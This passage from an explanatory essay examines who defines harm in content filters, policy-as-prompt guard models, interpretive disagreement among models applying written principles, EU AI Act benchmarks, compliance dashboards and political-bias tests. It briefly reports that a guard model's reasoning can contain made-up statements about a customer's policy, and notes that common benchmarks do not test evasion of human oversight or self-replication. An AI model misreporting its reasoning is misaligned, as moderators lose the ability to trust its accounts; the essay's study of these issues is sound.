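| Sensitive information | Privacy; intellectual property; leaks of confidential company information (added) |
| Harmful advice | Specialised advice; other harmful advice (added) |
| Illicit acts | Non-violent crimes |

Their reasons were practical. Public datasets contained too few examples of some hazards, such as weapons, to train a separate category for each. They grouped other hazards that had features in common, such as hate and defamation, which both attack an identifiable target. They left out election disinformation because the relevant part of the standard was still unstable. Each category has a default threshold of 0.5, which customers can change.

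The labels introduced a second interpretation of harm, because Da Cruz Filho and colleagues had Llama Guard 3 label about 97,000 prompts and their small models learned to reproduce its judgements. They avoided the circularity of the Perspective studies by testing the models on 6,361 examples whose labels did not come from Llama Guard. The smallest of their text-generating models wrongly flagged 3.8% of harmless prompts, against 4.8% for Llama Guard 3. The difference is about six prompts in 600, and they do not claim to have surpassed the larger model.

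Combining hazards into fewer categories gives customers less control, though. A political forum might want to block hate speech but leave accusations against named politicians to its human moderators. MLCommons lists hate and defamation as separate hazards, but this filter uses one score and one threshold for both, so the forum would have to block both or neither.

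## Do customers gain control when they write the filter's policy themselves?

The political forum could keep hate speech and defamation apart if it wrote the categories itself. Policy-as-prompt makes this possible. The customer gives a language model a written policy as an instruction, or prompt, to apply to each piece of content.

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model that lets customers write their own policy. It comes in two sizes and is open-weight, so anyone can download it, modify it and run it on their own computers.

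### How a policy becomes a verdict

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the builders of a conventional filter collect thousands of examples that people have labelled under a policy, and the filter learns to reproduce the labels. The filter does not contain the policy itself, so the builders have to retrain it when the policy changes.

A customer of gpt-oss-safeguard supplies a policy and the content to check against it. A video game forum, for example, could write a policy on posts that discuss cheating. The model generates a chain of reasoning about how the policy applies to a post, followed by a conclusion. The forum decides whether a violation leads to deletion, a warning or a human review. If the moderators later want to allow posts that report cheats, they edit the policy, and the model applies the new version to the next post.

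Other people still make some of the choices. OpenAI lets the customer choose among three levels of reasoning effort (low, medium and high), according to *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, a page that accompanies the download. Many customers will also run the model through someone else's software. Mozilla.ai's *gpt-oss-safeguard* documents a tool that adds an instruction to the customer's policy so that every reply ends in "VIOLATION" or "SAFE". A moderator who wanted a third answer for doubtful posts would have to change the tool.

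In the most demanding test in OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), a model received several policies at once and scored a point only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. GPT-5, a much larger general-purpose model, scored 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool, scored 52.2%. Because the scoring is so strict, these figures understate how accurately the models apply each policy. The report does not give the number of policies per test, but a model that applied each of five policies correctly 86% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 47% of the time.

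On two public datasets, the models scored between 79% and 83% on F1, a measure that falls when a filter flags harmless text or misses harmful text. But OpenAI ran these tests with its own safety policies or a short prompt adapted from them, so the game forum can't tell from the scores how well the model would apply a policy on cheating. OpenAI also tested the models on general knowledge questions in 14 languages, and the larger one scored 84% in French but 60% in Yoruba at the highest effort. OpenAI notes that these tests do not directly measure how well the model applies a policy.

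OpenAI reports two limitations of gpt-oss-safeguard. It can be less accurate than a conventional filter trained on tens of thousands of good examples, and it can be too slow and expensive to run on everything a platform publishes. OpenAI handles the cost of running Safety Reasoner partly by using smaller, faster filters to select content that needs a closer look. A customer that did the same would apply its own policy only to the posts the first filter selected, and somebody else might have defined what that filter looks for.

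### The case for customer control

Even so, the customer gains a lot. ROOST, which supports open-source safety tools and worked with OpenAI on the release of gpt-oss-safeguard, calls the approach "bring your own policy" in *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*. It stresses that organisations no longer have to adopt OpenAI's rules, and points out that nobody can withdraw the model. A forum that downloads the model can keep the same version as long as it likes, whereas Perspective's customers had to accept each retraining and will soon lose the service.

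The policy is also written in ordinary language. Wallach and colleagues wanted builders to write down their definitions so that people could dispute them without reading code, and a forum that publishes its prompt does this. A user who thinks the definition of harassment is too broad can quote the sentence and propose another. With Perspective, the working definition consisted of judgements by crowdworkers whom nobody outside Jigsaw could identify.

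But many customers will not write their own definition. In March 2026 OpenAI published ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, covering subjects such as graphic violence, dangerous challenges and romantic roleplay. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) explains that even experienced teams struggle to turn a safety goal into precise rules. OpenAI wrote the policies with advice from outside groups, including Common Sense Media, and calls them a starting point that developers should adapt. Some developers will probably use them unchanged, just as the data scientist who found no threshold in Fairlearn took one from another toolkit. OpenAI would then again supply the definition of harm, though customers could read and edit it.

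### One rule, two readings

A customer who does write the policy still depends on the model to interpret it. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar guard model built at the gaming platform Roblox. The paper mentions "dating" as a category that may be acceptable in a product for adults but not in one for under-18s. Suppose a discussion site for teenagers adopts the rule "Block dating content" and receives two posts. In the first, a 16-year-old asks how to tell her boyfriend that she wants to go to a different university. In the second, someone who gives no age invites "anyone bored near Leeds" to meet up on Saturday.

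One reasonable reading takes "dating content" in its ordinary sense, as content about dating, so the model blocks the question about the boyfriend and allows the invitation, which doesn't mention romance. Another follows the rule's likely purpose, which is to stop strangers from using the site to meet children, so the model allows the question and blocks the invitation. The site's policy doesn't rule out either reading, although they give opposite results for both posts.

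The moderators could change the rule to "Block posts that seek a romantic partner or invite a stranger to meet in person". Both readings would then allow the first post and block the second, but the model would have to decide whether two users who have chatted on the site every day for a year are strangers. The moderators also can't fix a problem until they discover it, and they may never hear from a teenager whose question was blocked.

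The model's reasoning should help, since it may show how the model interpreted the policy. But OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain made-up content, including wording that does not reflect the customer's policy. A moderator who sees "the policy prohibits discussion of relationships" in the reasoning should therefore check that claim against the policy.

Training may also influence which reading of a policy the model applies. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner to apply policies by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts, and gpt-oss-safeguard is an open version of the same approach. When a customer's policy doesn't address a case, the model may rely on what it learned from those experts.

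### How far models agree about a rule

He and colleagues studied this problem in chatbots trained on written principles. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, the developer writes a list of principles, a model judges which responses follow them better, and training adjusts the chatbot to fit those judgements. He and colleagues compare these steps to legislation, adjudication and enforcement. A customer who uses policy-as-prompt is like the legislature, and the guard model is like a judge, but without precedents to follow or a higher court to correct it.

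He and colleagues turned 56 principles from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its Claude models into direct rules, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity". They showed five open models real conversations between people and a chatbot, and asked whether the chatbot's response complied with each rule. In a first test with 1,000 conversations, 20 of the 56 rules led at least one model to disagree with the others in more than half of them. For two rules, one about equality and one about desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

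They then took the five rules that had caused the most disagreement and tested them on 5,000 conversations. This time they also told the models how to interpret the rules, using 12 methods adapted from legal practice. One method was to stick closely to the words, and another was to follow the rule's purpose. To measure disagreement, they used entropy. If *p* is the share of judges who answer "yes", then

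*disagreement = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)*

The result is 0 when all the judges agree and 1 when they split evenly. For all five rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no instructions on interpretation. Adding instructions helped much more with some rules than with others. Most of the 12 methods helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only one removed more disagreement than it created for the rule about humanity's benefit.

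Rewriting the rules had a larger effect, though He and colleagues tested this differently. They had a single model apply each of the 12 methods in turn to simulate 12 interpreters, and chose five rules on which these interpreters had disagreed. The table gives the shortened rules and the average disagreement over the same 5,000 conversations.

| Original rule | Rewritten rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
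| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
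| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The average would be 0.413 if one of the 12 interpreters dissented in every conversation, and 0.033 if one dissented in about one conversation in 12.

The first three rewrites replace a duty to do something with a duty to avoid something, which probably explains much of the improvement. A soup recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so a literal interpreter could fail it under the original rule, while one who considered the rule's purpose would pass it. Both would pass it under the new rule. But a response that described torture without criticizing it could break the old rule and satisfy the new one. Seven people compared the old and new wording, and for each rewrite in the table most of them saw no substantial change in meaning, though a lawyer might see one in the torture rule.

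Other rewrites went badly wrong. One of the two rewriting techniques turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Interpreters can easily agree on whether a response contains a song, so they could apply the new rule consistently, but it was useless for addressing long-term risks. He and colleagues accept that a consistent rule may no longer do what its author intended, and they recommend human review of the final text.

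Testing a rule on only one model can also mislead customers. The equality rule was among the most stable when a single model applied it by different methods, with a disagreement score of at most 0.029. Yet it was one of the two rules that most often split the panel of five models. A customer who tested such a rule on one model could conclude that it was clear, then get different decisions after switching to another.

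Models aren't neutral even without instructions on how to interpret the rules. All five models tended towards broad readings, though most read a few rules narrowly, including one against toxicity and racism. A customer who wants "dating content" to have a narrow meaning should therefore spell that out.

These results may exaggerate the problem for content filters. Rules about humanity's future are vaguer than most moderation policies, and the models date from 2024 and 2025. Rules against insults and threats were among the most stable in the single-model test. But the equality rule's two results differed, which suggests that customers should test such rules on more than one model.

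### When a policy's own rules conflict

Most policies contain several rules, which may conflict. A forum's policy might ban personal attacks but protect criticism of politicians. If a user calls a minister a liar, the model has to give one rule priority.

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, studied how people and models judge which of two chatbot responses is better. They call the freedom annotators have in these judgments "alignment discretion". There is consensus if at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other. There is conflict if two principles favour different responses. For instance, telling someone with a headache to take an aspirin may be more helpful, but telling them to see a doctor better fits a principle of referring people to experts. If no principle favours either response, there is indifference, and the annotator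 has no guidance.

Buyl and colleagues applied 21 principles to two public datasets, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University (PKU), in which people had chosen between pairs of responses. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which response each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of the pairs. In the rest, they either agreed or favoured neither response.

Even where there was consensus, the human annotators went against it 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's dataset and 14.4% of the time in PKU's. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too harsh. The 21 principles came from a separate project, so the annotators were not disobeying their instructions. The consensus was also based on GPT-4o's judgments of what the principles required. GPT-4o's own choices went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, which is expected because GPT-4o also determined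 it. The human figures therefore partly measure how often people disagree with GPT-4o.

Buyl and colleagues ranked the principles by how often each prevailed when it conflicted with each of the others, much as chess ratings rank players by their wins. In Anthropic's dataset, the human annotators gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom, as one would expect in this part of the dataset, which was about avoiding harm.

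The models' priorities differed from those of the human annotators. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 generally ranked supporting democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views near the top. The table shows the share of pairs of principles that each model ranked in the opposite order from the annotators. Two unrelated rankings would differ on about half the pairs.

| Model | Anthropic's dataset | PKU's dataset |
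|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.8% | 16.1% |

All three models are now old, and the margins of error are several points wide. But a forum that lists its rules without ranking them should expect the model's priorities to differ from its moderators'. The forum can reduce the problem by adding a sentence such as "If a post criticises a politician's public conduct, allow it even if it is insulting". It could not add that sentence to a filter with fixed categories, so policy-as-prompt gives the forum more control here.

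Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, doubts that any list of rules could remove the need for judgement. Drawing on hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation, he argues that what a principle requires becomes definite only in relation to a particular case. The forum's new sentence is an example, because somebody still has to decide whether a minister's affair is "public conduct".

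Razeghi also warns that developers often test a chatbot by asking it to choose between responses that someone else has written. Such a test will not reveal whether the chatbot would ask a question or refuse to answer in real use. This matters less for a filter, which only labels text that other people have written. But the customer's test posts still have to resemble the real ones. If the teenagers' site tested its dating rule only on posts from people looking for partners, it would not find out how the model treats questions about boyfriends.

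### Layout, deliberation and blame

Customers may not realise that a policy's wording and formatting also affect what the filter blocks. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) tested this at Spotify with requests that users had typed to create playlists. They asked GPT-4o mini to classify the requests, which moderators had already labelled, under several versions of the same policy. A version with bullet points and sections was the most accurate, and a wordy one was the least accurate. Two other versions, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, were almost equally accurate, at 78.9% and 79.0%, but the model classified some requests differently under each. An employee who tidied up the punctuation could therefore change which users the filter blocked without noticeably changing its overall accuracy.

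Palla and colleagues recommend testing several layouts and recording every change to the prompt, with the reasons for it. They also say that when a company stops using people to label examples, it loses annotators who tried out the policy on hypothetical cases and reported where it was unclear. Without them, policy writers may come to prefer rules that a model handles well over rules that suit the community. If the filter makes a mistake, it can be hard to tell whether the policy, the model or the combination caused it, and the policy writer, the prompt engineer and the model's developer can each blame the others.

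*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to communities run by volunteers. Volunteer moderators discuss difficult cases, hear appeals and change the rules as local norms change. If a model takes over the decisions, they lose some of the experience they need to revise the rules well. They may also start to write rules that the model will understand, and some may keep the prompt secret from the members it governs. The paper concludes that models should only assist human moderators, because a model cannot take responsibility for a decision.

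The paper makes an argument and does not measure how often these losses occur. A small group of volunteers facing thousands of posts a day may have little time for discussion anyway, and could use a model to clear the easy cases. But a written policy does not by itself give users a way to appeal, so the teenagers' site would have to set up an appeals process and find people to run it.

Neumann and colleagues also point out that the customer's prompt is rarely the only one the model receives. Models rank instructions by source and give the developer's priority over the customer's. This matters most for customers who use a general-purpose model over the internet. Someone who runs gpt-oss-safeguard on their own computer can write the system message, which is the model's highest-ranking instruction. A customer who rents the same model from a hosting company may not be able to, because OpenAI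 trained the model to prioritize the system message and expected hosts to use that message to set their own limits.

### How developers resolve ambiguity in their own policies

When a customer uses a general-purpose model as a filter, the developer's policy for the model's behaviour, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, also applies. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy and instruction has a level of authority. If they conflict, the model should follow the "letter and spirit" of the one with the higher authority. OpenAI's rules can therefore override a customer's policy, and the model has to interpret the spirit of those rules as well as their wording.

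OpenAI also sets the purposes behind the rules. The October version of its *Model Spec* (2025) listed three goals: to make models that help developers and users, to prevent serious harm, and to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational damage. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) describes how OpenAI reorganised the document a year later. It now sets out five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. Within OpenAI's limits, models should serve what people value and normally treat instructions as the clearest evidence of it. OpenAI argues that more capable models need to use judgement where instructions don't settle what to do, so it now leaves more of the interpretation to the model.

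Anthropic used to avoid part of the problem by having the model draw a single principle for each judgement during training, according to an explanation quoted by Buyl and colleagues. This left open how to weigh one principle against another. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution, under which Claude should resolve unclear passages by choosing the interpretation that makes the document most coherent, considering the wording, Anthropic's explanations and views on particular cases, and Claude's own understanding of Anthropic's broader intentions.

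Anthropic's explanations now partly answer a criticism by He and colleagues, who noted that developers' principles came without anything like the legislative records that help judges interpret a statute. But in both companies' systems, the model makes the first decision, and the company's intentions are an important part of the test. A customer who thinks the model has misread the document can complain, but only the company can change the text or retrain the model.

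## What do vendors supply when an AI law names a property but no test?

A company that has to comply with the EU's AI Act cannot decide for itself what "robust" or "discriminatory" means, the way a forum can write its own definition of harassment. The standards that should explain most of these words are late. In the meantime, researchers and vendors have built tools that turn the Act into tests, questionnaires and scores.

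COMPL-AI is a free set of tests for large language models, released in October 2024 by ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) started from six ethical principles in the preamble of the EU AI Act. They collected the articles that bear on each principle, restated them as technical requirements, and matched these to existing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Each benchmark produces a score between 0 and 1. They then tested 12 models, all of them now old.

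### From "discriminatory impacts" to film recommendations

Under one of the six principles, AI systems should avoid "discriminatory impacts and unfair biases that are prohibited by Union or national law". The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to document potentially discriminatory impacts. Guldimann and colleagues associate bias with stereotypes and fairness with unequal treatment in decisions, and they chose two benchmarks for fairness.

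One gives the model at least ten facts about a person and asks whether that person earns more than a certain amount. The score depends on how differently the model treats men and women:

*income score = 1 − (gap in selection rates + larger gap in error rates) ÷ 2*

The selection rate here is the share of each sex that the model puts in the higher income group. The second gap is the difference in true positive rates or in false positive rates, whichever is larger. The earlier hiring tool, which accepted 50% of group A and 32% of group B with equal error rates, would have gaps of 0.18 and 0. It would score 0.91, although its impact ratio of 0.64 fails the four-fifths rule.

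A model that put everybody in the higher income group would score a perfect 1.00, because the formula doesn't measure accuracy. Guldimann and colleagues measure accuracy in their capability benchmarks, but those cover other tasks, such as school science and coding. Two of the 12 models scored 1.00 on income, and the published scores don't show whether they predicted income equally well for men and women or gave nearly everyone the same answer.

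In the other benchmark, a model lists 20 films by a particular director, first for a user described neutrally and then for one with a stated characteristic, such as a religion. The score is the number of films on both lists divided by the number of different films across the two lists. If 15 films match, the score is 15 ÷ 25, or 0.60. The benchmark covers eight characteristics, takes the lowest-scoring group for each, and averages the results. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.13, which corresponds to fewer than five matching films out of 20.

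This probably does not measure discrimination in the Act's sense. A court would ask whether the different treatment harmed anyone and whether there was a good reason for it. The characteristics include occupation and continent but not sexual orientation, which EU employment law protects. A model that varied its lists at random would also score badly, even if it treated every group alike.

GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.88 on income and 0.13 on films, which average to 0.50 for fairness. Combining that with its 0.86 for bias gives 0.68 for the whole principle of "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness". Someone who sees only the 0.68 cannot tell that the weakest result came from film lists.

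Other requirements changed just as much on the way to a score.

| What the Act asks for | What COMPL-AI measured | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| People can interpret the output | Whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy on trivia and on film titles written in emojis | 0.98 |
| Protection of personal data | Whether the model reveals email addresses from one public dataset | 1.00 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated text | Whether the provider offers a working watermark | 0.00 |
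| Prevention of harmful output | How toxic the replies are, according to Detoxify | 0.98 |
| Human oversight | No test | None |

Guldimann and colleagues left out human oversight because they considered it a requirement for the whole system, not the underlying model. They acknowledge that their privacy test is weak, since every model passed because the test could not detect memorised data in any of them. Detoxify largely reproduces Jigsaw's idea of a toxic comment, so that idea now helps determine a score for compliance with EU law.

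The overall scores also depend on how COMPL-AI combines the results. Guldimann and colleagues use simple averages because the Act does not rank its requirements. But unranked requirements are not necessarily equally important, and a simple average lets a good score on one make up for a failure on another. The order of models can also depend on what is averaged. Averaging over principles puts Yi-34B ahead of Llama 2-13B, 0.75 to 0.74, but averaging over technical requirements puts it behind, 0.68 to 0.69.

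### How a research tool becomes a verdict

A European Commission spokesperson, quoted by LatticeFlow AI (2024), welcomed COMPL-AI as "a first step" in translating the Act into technical requirements. Guldimann and colleagues state that it is not official auditing software and that nobody can convert its scores into findings of compliance until standards exist. But INSAIT later used the framework to announce "serious compliance gaps" in smaller versions of DeepSeek's models, and most people who read that announcement will not have read the disclaimer.

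COMPL-AI still has a big advantage over a vendor's private checklist. It links each test to particular articles of the Act and publishes the code, so a critic can find the film benchmark and object to it.

The tests are also changing. The project page for *COMPL-AI*, by ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, describes an update meant partly to keep the benchmarks difficult for the newest models, and warns that old and new scores are not comparable. A provider's score could therefore change even if the law and the provider's model stayed the same. As of March 2026, the list of benchmarks still included both fairness benchmarks but had no tests for copyright, privacy or watermarks.

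Reusing existing benchmarks can also leave some risks untested, because their creators had other purposes in mind. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, compared 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks with the risks listed in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. They used a language model to classify the questions and checked the method against a sample that people had labelled. On average, 61.6% of the relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned its reliability. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Question-and-answer benchmarks like these are a poor way to find out whether a model would evade oversight, and developers may test for these dangers in other ways. But a provider that relied only on these six benchmarks would have no evidence about some of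 the most serious risks in the code.

### When is a control "met"?

Many companies will deal with AI law through a governance platform, software that lists legal duties as controls and tracks the work on each. One example is Microsoft's Purview Compliance Manager. Microsoft says it has more than 360 regulatory templates, including its templates for the AI Act and for the voluntary AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Each template breaks a regulation into "improvement actions", which are worth different numbers of points depending on the risk Microsoft associates with them.

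Microsoft says the percentage the customer sees measures progress in completing the recommended actions, and it leaves the customer to judge whether the controls work. Actions that Microsoft carries out itself also earn points, according to its *Examine the Compliance Manager dashboard*. If an assessment is worth 200 points and Microsoft's own actions account for 80, a customer that has done nothing starts at 40%. Completing actions worth another 60 points raises the score to 70%, whether or not those actions made the customer's AI system safer.

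That is a sensible way to organise work. Microsoft does not present the percentage as a legal opinion, but a manager or a buyer might mistake it for one. Microsoft also chose the actions and their weights, so a customer who follows the template follows Microsoft's reading of the Act. Microsoft has since announced an AI feature that converts a regulation's PDF into a template, which means software makes the first attempt at deciding what the regulation requires.

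### A hiring rule in Singapore

Governments and international bodies also publish or recommend tools of this kind. In *Risky Analysis*, Kaye and Dixon (2023) reviewed guidance, questionnaires, scoring systems and software from around the world for the World Privacy Forum. They interviewed experts and compared the tools with research published between 2017 and 2023. They looked for three measures that researchers had criticised, which were the four-fifths rule and two methods for explaining an AI system's decision, SHAP and LIME. SHAP and LIME approximate a complicated model with a simpler one, which can misrepresent how the complicated model works.

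In a later summary, Kaye (2024) reports that more than 38% of 18 selected tools, or seven, mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of SHAP, LIME and the four-fifths rule. Andrews, in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*, reports that six of the 18 referred to SHAP or LIME, which are both explanation methods. So at most one tool was counted for the four-fifths rule alone. A passing mention also counts the same as a built-in calculation. The figure shows that questionable methods had reached official guidance, but not that 38% of the tools gave wrong results.

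Andrews reports, though, that the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which regulates the country's banks, mentioned Aequitas and the four-fifths rule in its method for assessing fairness. A US guideline on hiring had thus reached advice for Asian financial firms through a University of Chicago toolkit. Kaye told Andrews that she did not know how much the reference affected the method in practice.

Catalogues help such methods to spread. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a large online catalogue of AI governance tools. Kaye and Dixon found at least 12 entries that used or mentioned the criticised measures, and Andrews gives the number as 15. An OECD official told Andrews that the organisation agreed with the concerns but could not vet every tool and did not endorse any. A government department that finds a tool in the catalogue may well assume that the OECD has vetted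 or endorsed it.

Kaye and Dixon describe Chilean guidance from 2022 that tells a public body buying an AI system to decide which fairness metrics are appropriate, rather than leave this to the vendor. The public body and the vendor are then meant to work out the final choice together. This requires officials who understand the metrics, but it puts the decision with a body that answers to the public.

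### Who is supposed to do the work?

A tool is also built on assumptions about who will use it. Wong, Madaio and Merrill studied 27 AI ethics toolkits in *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2023). They found that the help the toolkits gave did not match the ethical work they called for, particularly on how to deal with power inside an organisation. An engineer might learn how to calculate a fairness metric but get no advice on what to do if a manager wants to launch the product despite a poor result.

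*A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (Hollanek, Vignali and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies rarely use such toolkits. Academics often write them without knowing how companies work, while industry teams tend to reduce ethics to ticking boxes. UK academics and an Italian AI company tried to avoid both problems by building a free web tool for the AI Act together.

The designers aimed the tool at product managers, who work with every part of a project. Its tasks include considering whether to use AI at all, consulting the people the system will affect, and giving them a way to complain. Some of these go beyond the Act, and the tool marks which tasks the law requires. The designers first planned not to let teams mark tasks as complete, because they thought a team should keep returning to these questions. But the company's members pointed out that projects have deadlines,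 so the designers settled on colours that show progress, without checkmarks or percentages.

Several of the 74 people in the trials still asked whether finishing every task would make them "fully compliant". The designers added a page on what users could expect. The question suggests that a careful interface has limited effect when users most want assurance that they are obeying the law.

Hollanek and colleagues also interpret the Act, and they say openly that they read its duties through feminist and anti-racist ideas. Someone who rejects those ideas can therefore see where they affect the interpretation. But companies can copy the tool and delete sections, and the parts about justice may be the first they remove. During the project a global consultancy bought the Italian company, and it now offers its clients customised private copies while keeping the main version free. The trials tested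 whether people could use the tool but didn't test whether it led to fairer systems.

### Political neutrality as a condition of sale

The US government has gone further by making vendor-supplied tests part of how it buys AI. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". Models must be truthful, which includes admitting uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

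The order contains no test of neutrality. It directed the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, to write guidance that gave vendors latitude and let them disclose ideological judgements through documents such as system prompts, specifications and evaluations. The office's December 2025 memorandum told agencies to obtain documentation about a model and a way for users to report problem outputs, but it did not prescribe a benchmark or a passing score.

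By then, OpenAI had published a test in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025), and Anthropic had published one in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025). Neither test is an official way to satisfy the order, but both show what a developer might offer an agency as evidence.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | About 500, covering 100 topics from five political angles | 1,350 pairs, covering 150 topics from opposing sides |
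| What the grader compares | One reply with a list of faults | Two replies with each other |
| What counts as neutral | The model states no political opinion of its own, does not inflame or dismiss the user's view, covers the main perspectives, and does not refuse without good reason | The model helps both sides equally well, with separate scores for acknowledging opposing views and for refusals |
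| Grader | An OpenAI model | An Anthropic model |

These definitions can lead to different verdicts. Suppose one user asks why conservatives hate the poor, and another asks why liberals hate their country. A chatbot that eagerly agrees with both has treated them equally, so it could do well on Anthropic's main measure, though probably not on Anthropic's measure for opposing views. OpenAI's grader would mark down both replies for inflaming the user's position. A chatbot that agreed with only one of the users should do badly on both companies' tests.

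Equal treatment can also conflict with the order's demand for truth. If two users ask for help defending opposite claims about a past election, and only one claim is true, an accurate chatbot will give the user defending the false one a less satisfying answer. A grader that looks for equal depth and enthusiasm might count this as bias. Neither test measures whether developers built in partisan judgements deliberately, which is what the order forbids. Training data can make a model lean to one side without anyone intending it.

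OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed any sign of political bias. Anthropic tested its own and competitors' models for even-handedness. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Newer models have since replaced most of these, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures are not comparable because they measure different things.

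There are good reasons to let developers build such tests. If the government wrote the test, the party in power would define neutrality for products that millions of people use. The order shows this danger because the one "ideological dogma" it singles out is diversity, equity and inclusion, which supporters and opponents view very differently. Developers can also check their tests against real conversations, which outsiders rarely see. Several competing published definitions also give critics more to examine than a single official one. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions so that others could run or change them.

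But a developer that writes the test can choose a definition its model already meets, or train the model until it does. If it also uses its own model as the grader, the grader may share the slant it is supposed to detect. Anthropic repeated its grading with GPT-5 and got broadly similar results, which makes simple favouritism less likely but doesn't rule out a slant that both companies' models share. Both tests also concentrate on US politics, and a view that is centrist there may be well to the left or right elsewhere.

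An agency could partly address this by running the same published test on every model it is considering, as Anthropic did, instead of accepting each vendor's own results. It would still have to decide how much bias is too much. The order requires contracts to make a vendor pay for removing its model if the agency ends the contract because the vendor broke the principles and failed to fix the problem. The vendor chooses how to demonstrate neutrality but, without an official threshold, cannot know in advance what result will satisfy the agency.

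## What happened when software applied benefits, tax and banking rules?

Tests of political neutrality are too new to have much of a record. Benefits agencies, tax filers and banks have used software to apply legal rules for decades, so researchers can compare what the programs did with what the law required.

### Nine hundred wrong rules in Colorado

In September 2004 Colorado launched a computer system to decide who qualified for food stamps, cash welfare and Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, traced what went wrong. A private vendor, EDS, built the rules engine, which worked through each case step by step. Programmers employed by the state turned the law into decision tables, which held the eligibility rules, but nobody had given them authority to change who qualified.

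Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system. Citron relied on the state's release notes, which described corrections to the tables.

| What the program did | What the law said |
|---|---|
| Applied income and asset limits to Medicaid patients with breast or cervical cancer | No such limits applied |
| Denied Medicaid to pregnant women who were "not in an approved facility" | This was not a ground for denial |
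| Stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems | A drug conviction did not disqualify anyone unless the court had found misuse of food stamps |
| Ignored phone bills when it calculated food stamps | Households could deduct them |
| Gave food stamps to students who worked less than 20 hours a week | These students did not qualify |

In each of these cases the program departed from settled law, whereas the students' versions of "undue hardship" were sometimes defensible readings of an unclear phrase. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) attributes the wrong rules in benefits systems more often to mistakes or inattention than to deliberate policy.

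Citron argues that the wrong rules were still new policy because they changed what thousands of people could receive. A US agency normally has to consult the public before it changes a rule for everyone, and it has to give a person notice and a chance to be heard before it cuts off their benefits. Colorado's system changed rules and cut off individuals' benefits at the same time, and the safeguards for both failed.

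Citron gives the example of a 60-year-old woman who loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Federal law treats people as homeless while they stay temporarily in someone else's home, for up to 90 days, and this status can increase their food stamps. The system prompts the caseworker to enter whether the woman is homeless and whether she is a "beggar", though no federal or state policy required the question about begging. If the system classifies her as not homeless, she can't find out why. The caseworker may have misunderstood her stay with her sister, a programmer may have wrongly excluded people who stay with relatives, or the answer about begging may have counted against her.

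The system made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. The share of food stamp decisions that were wrong rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%. One family received 71 conflicting notices about its Medicaid in six months.

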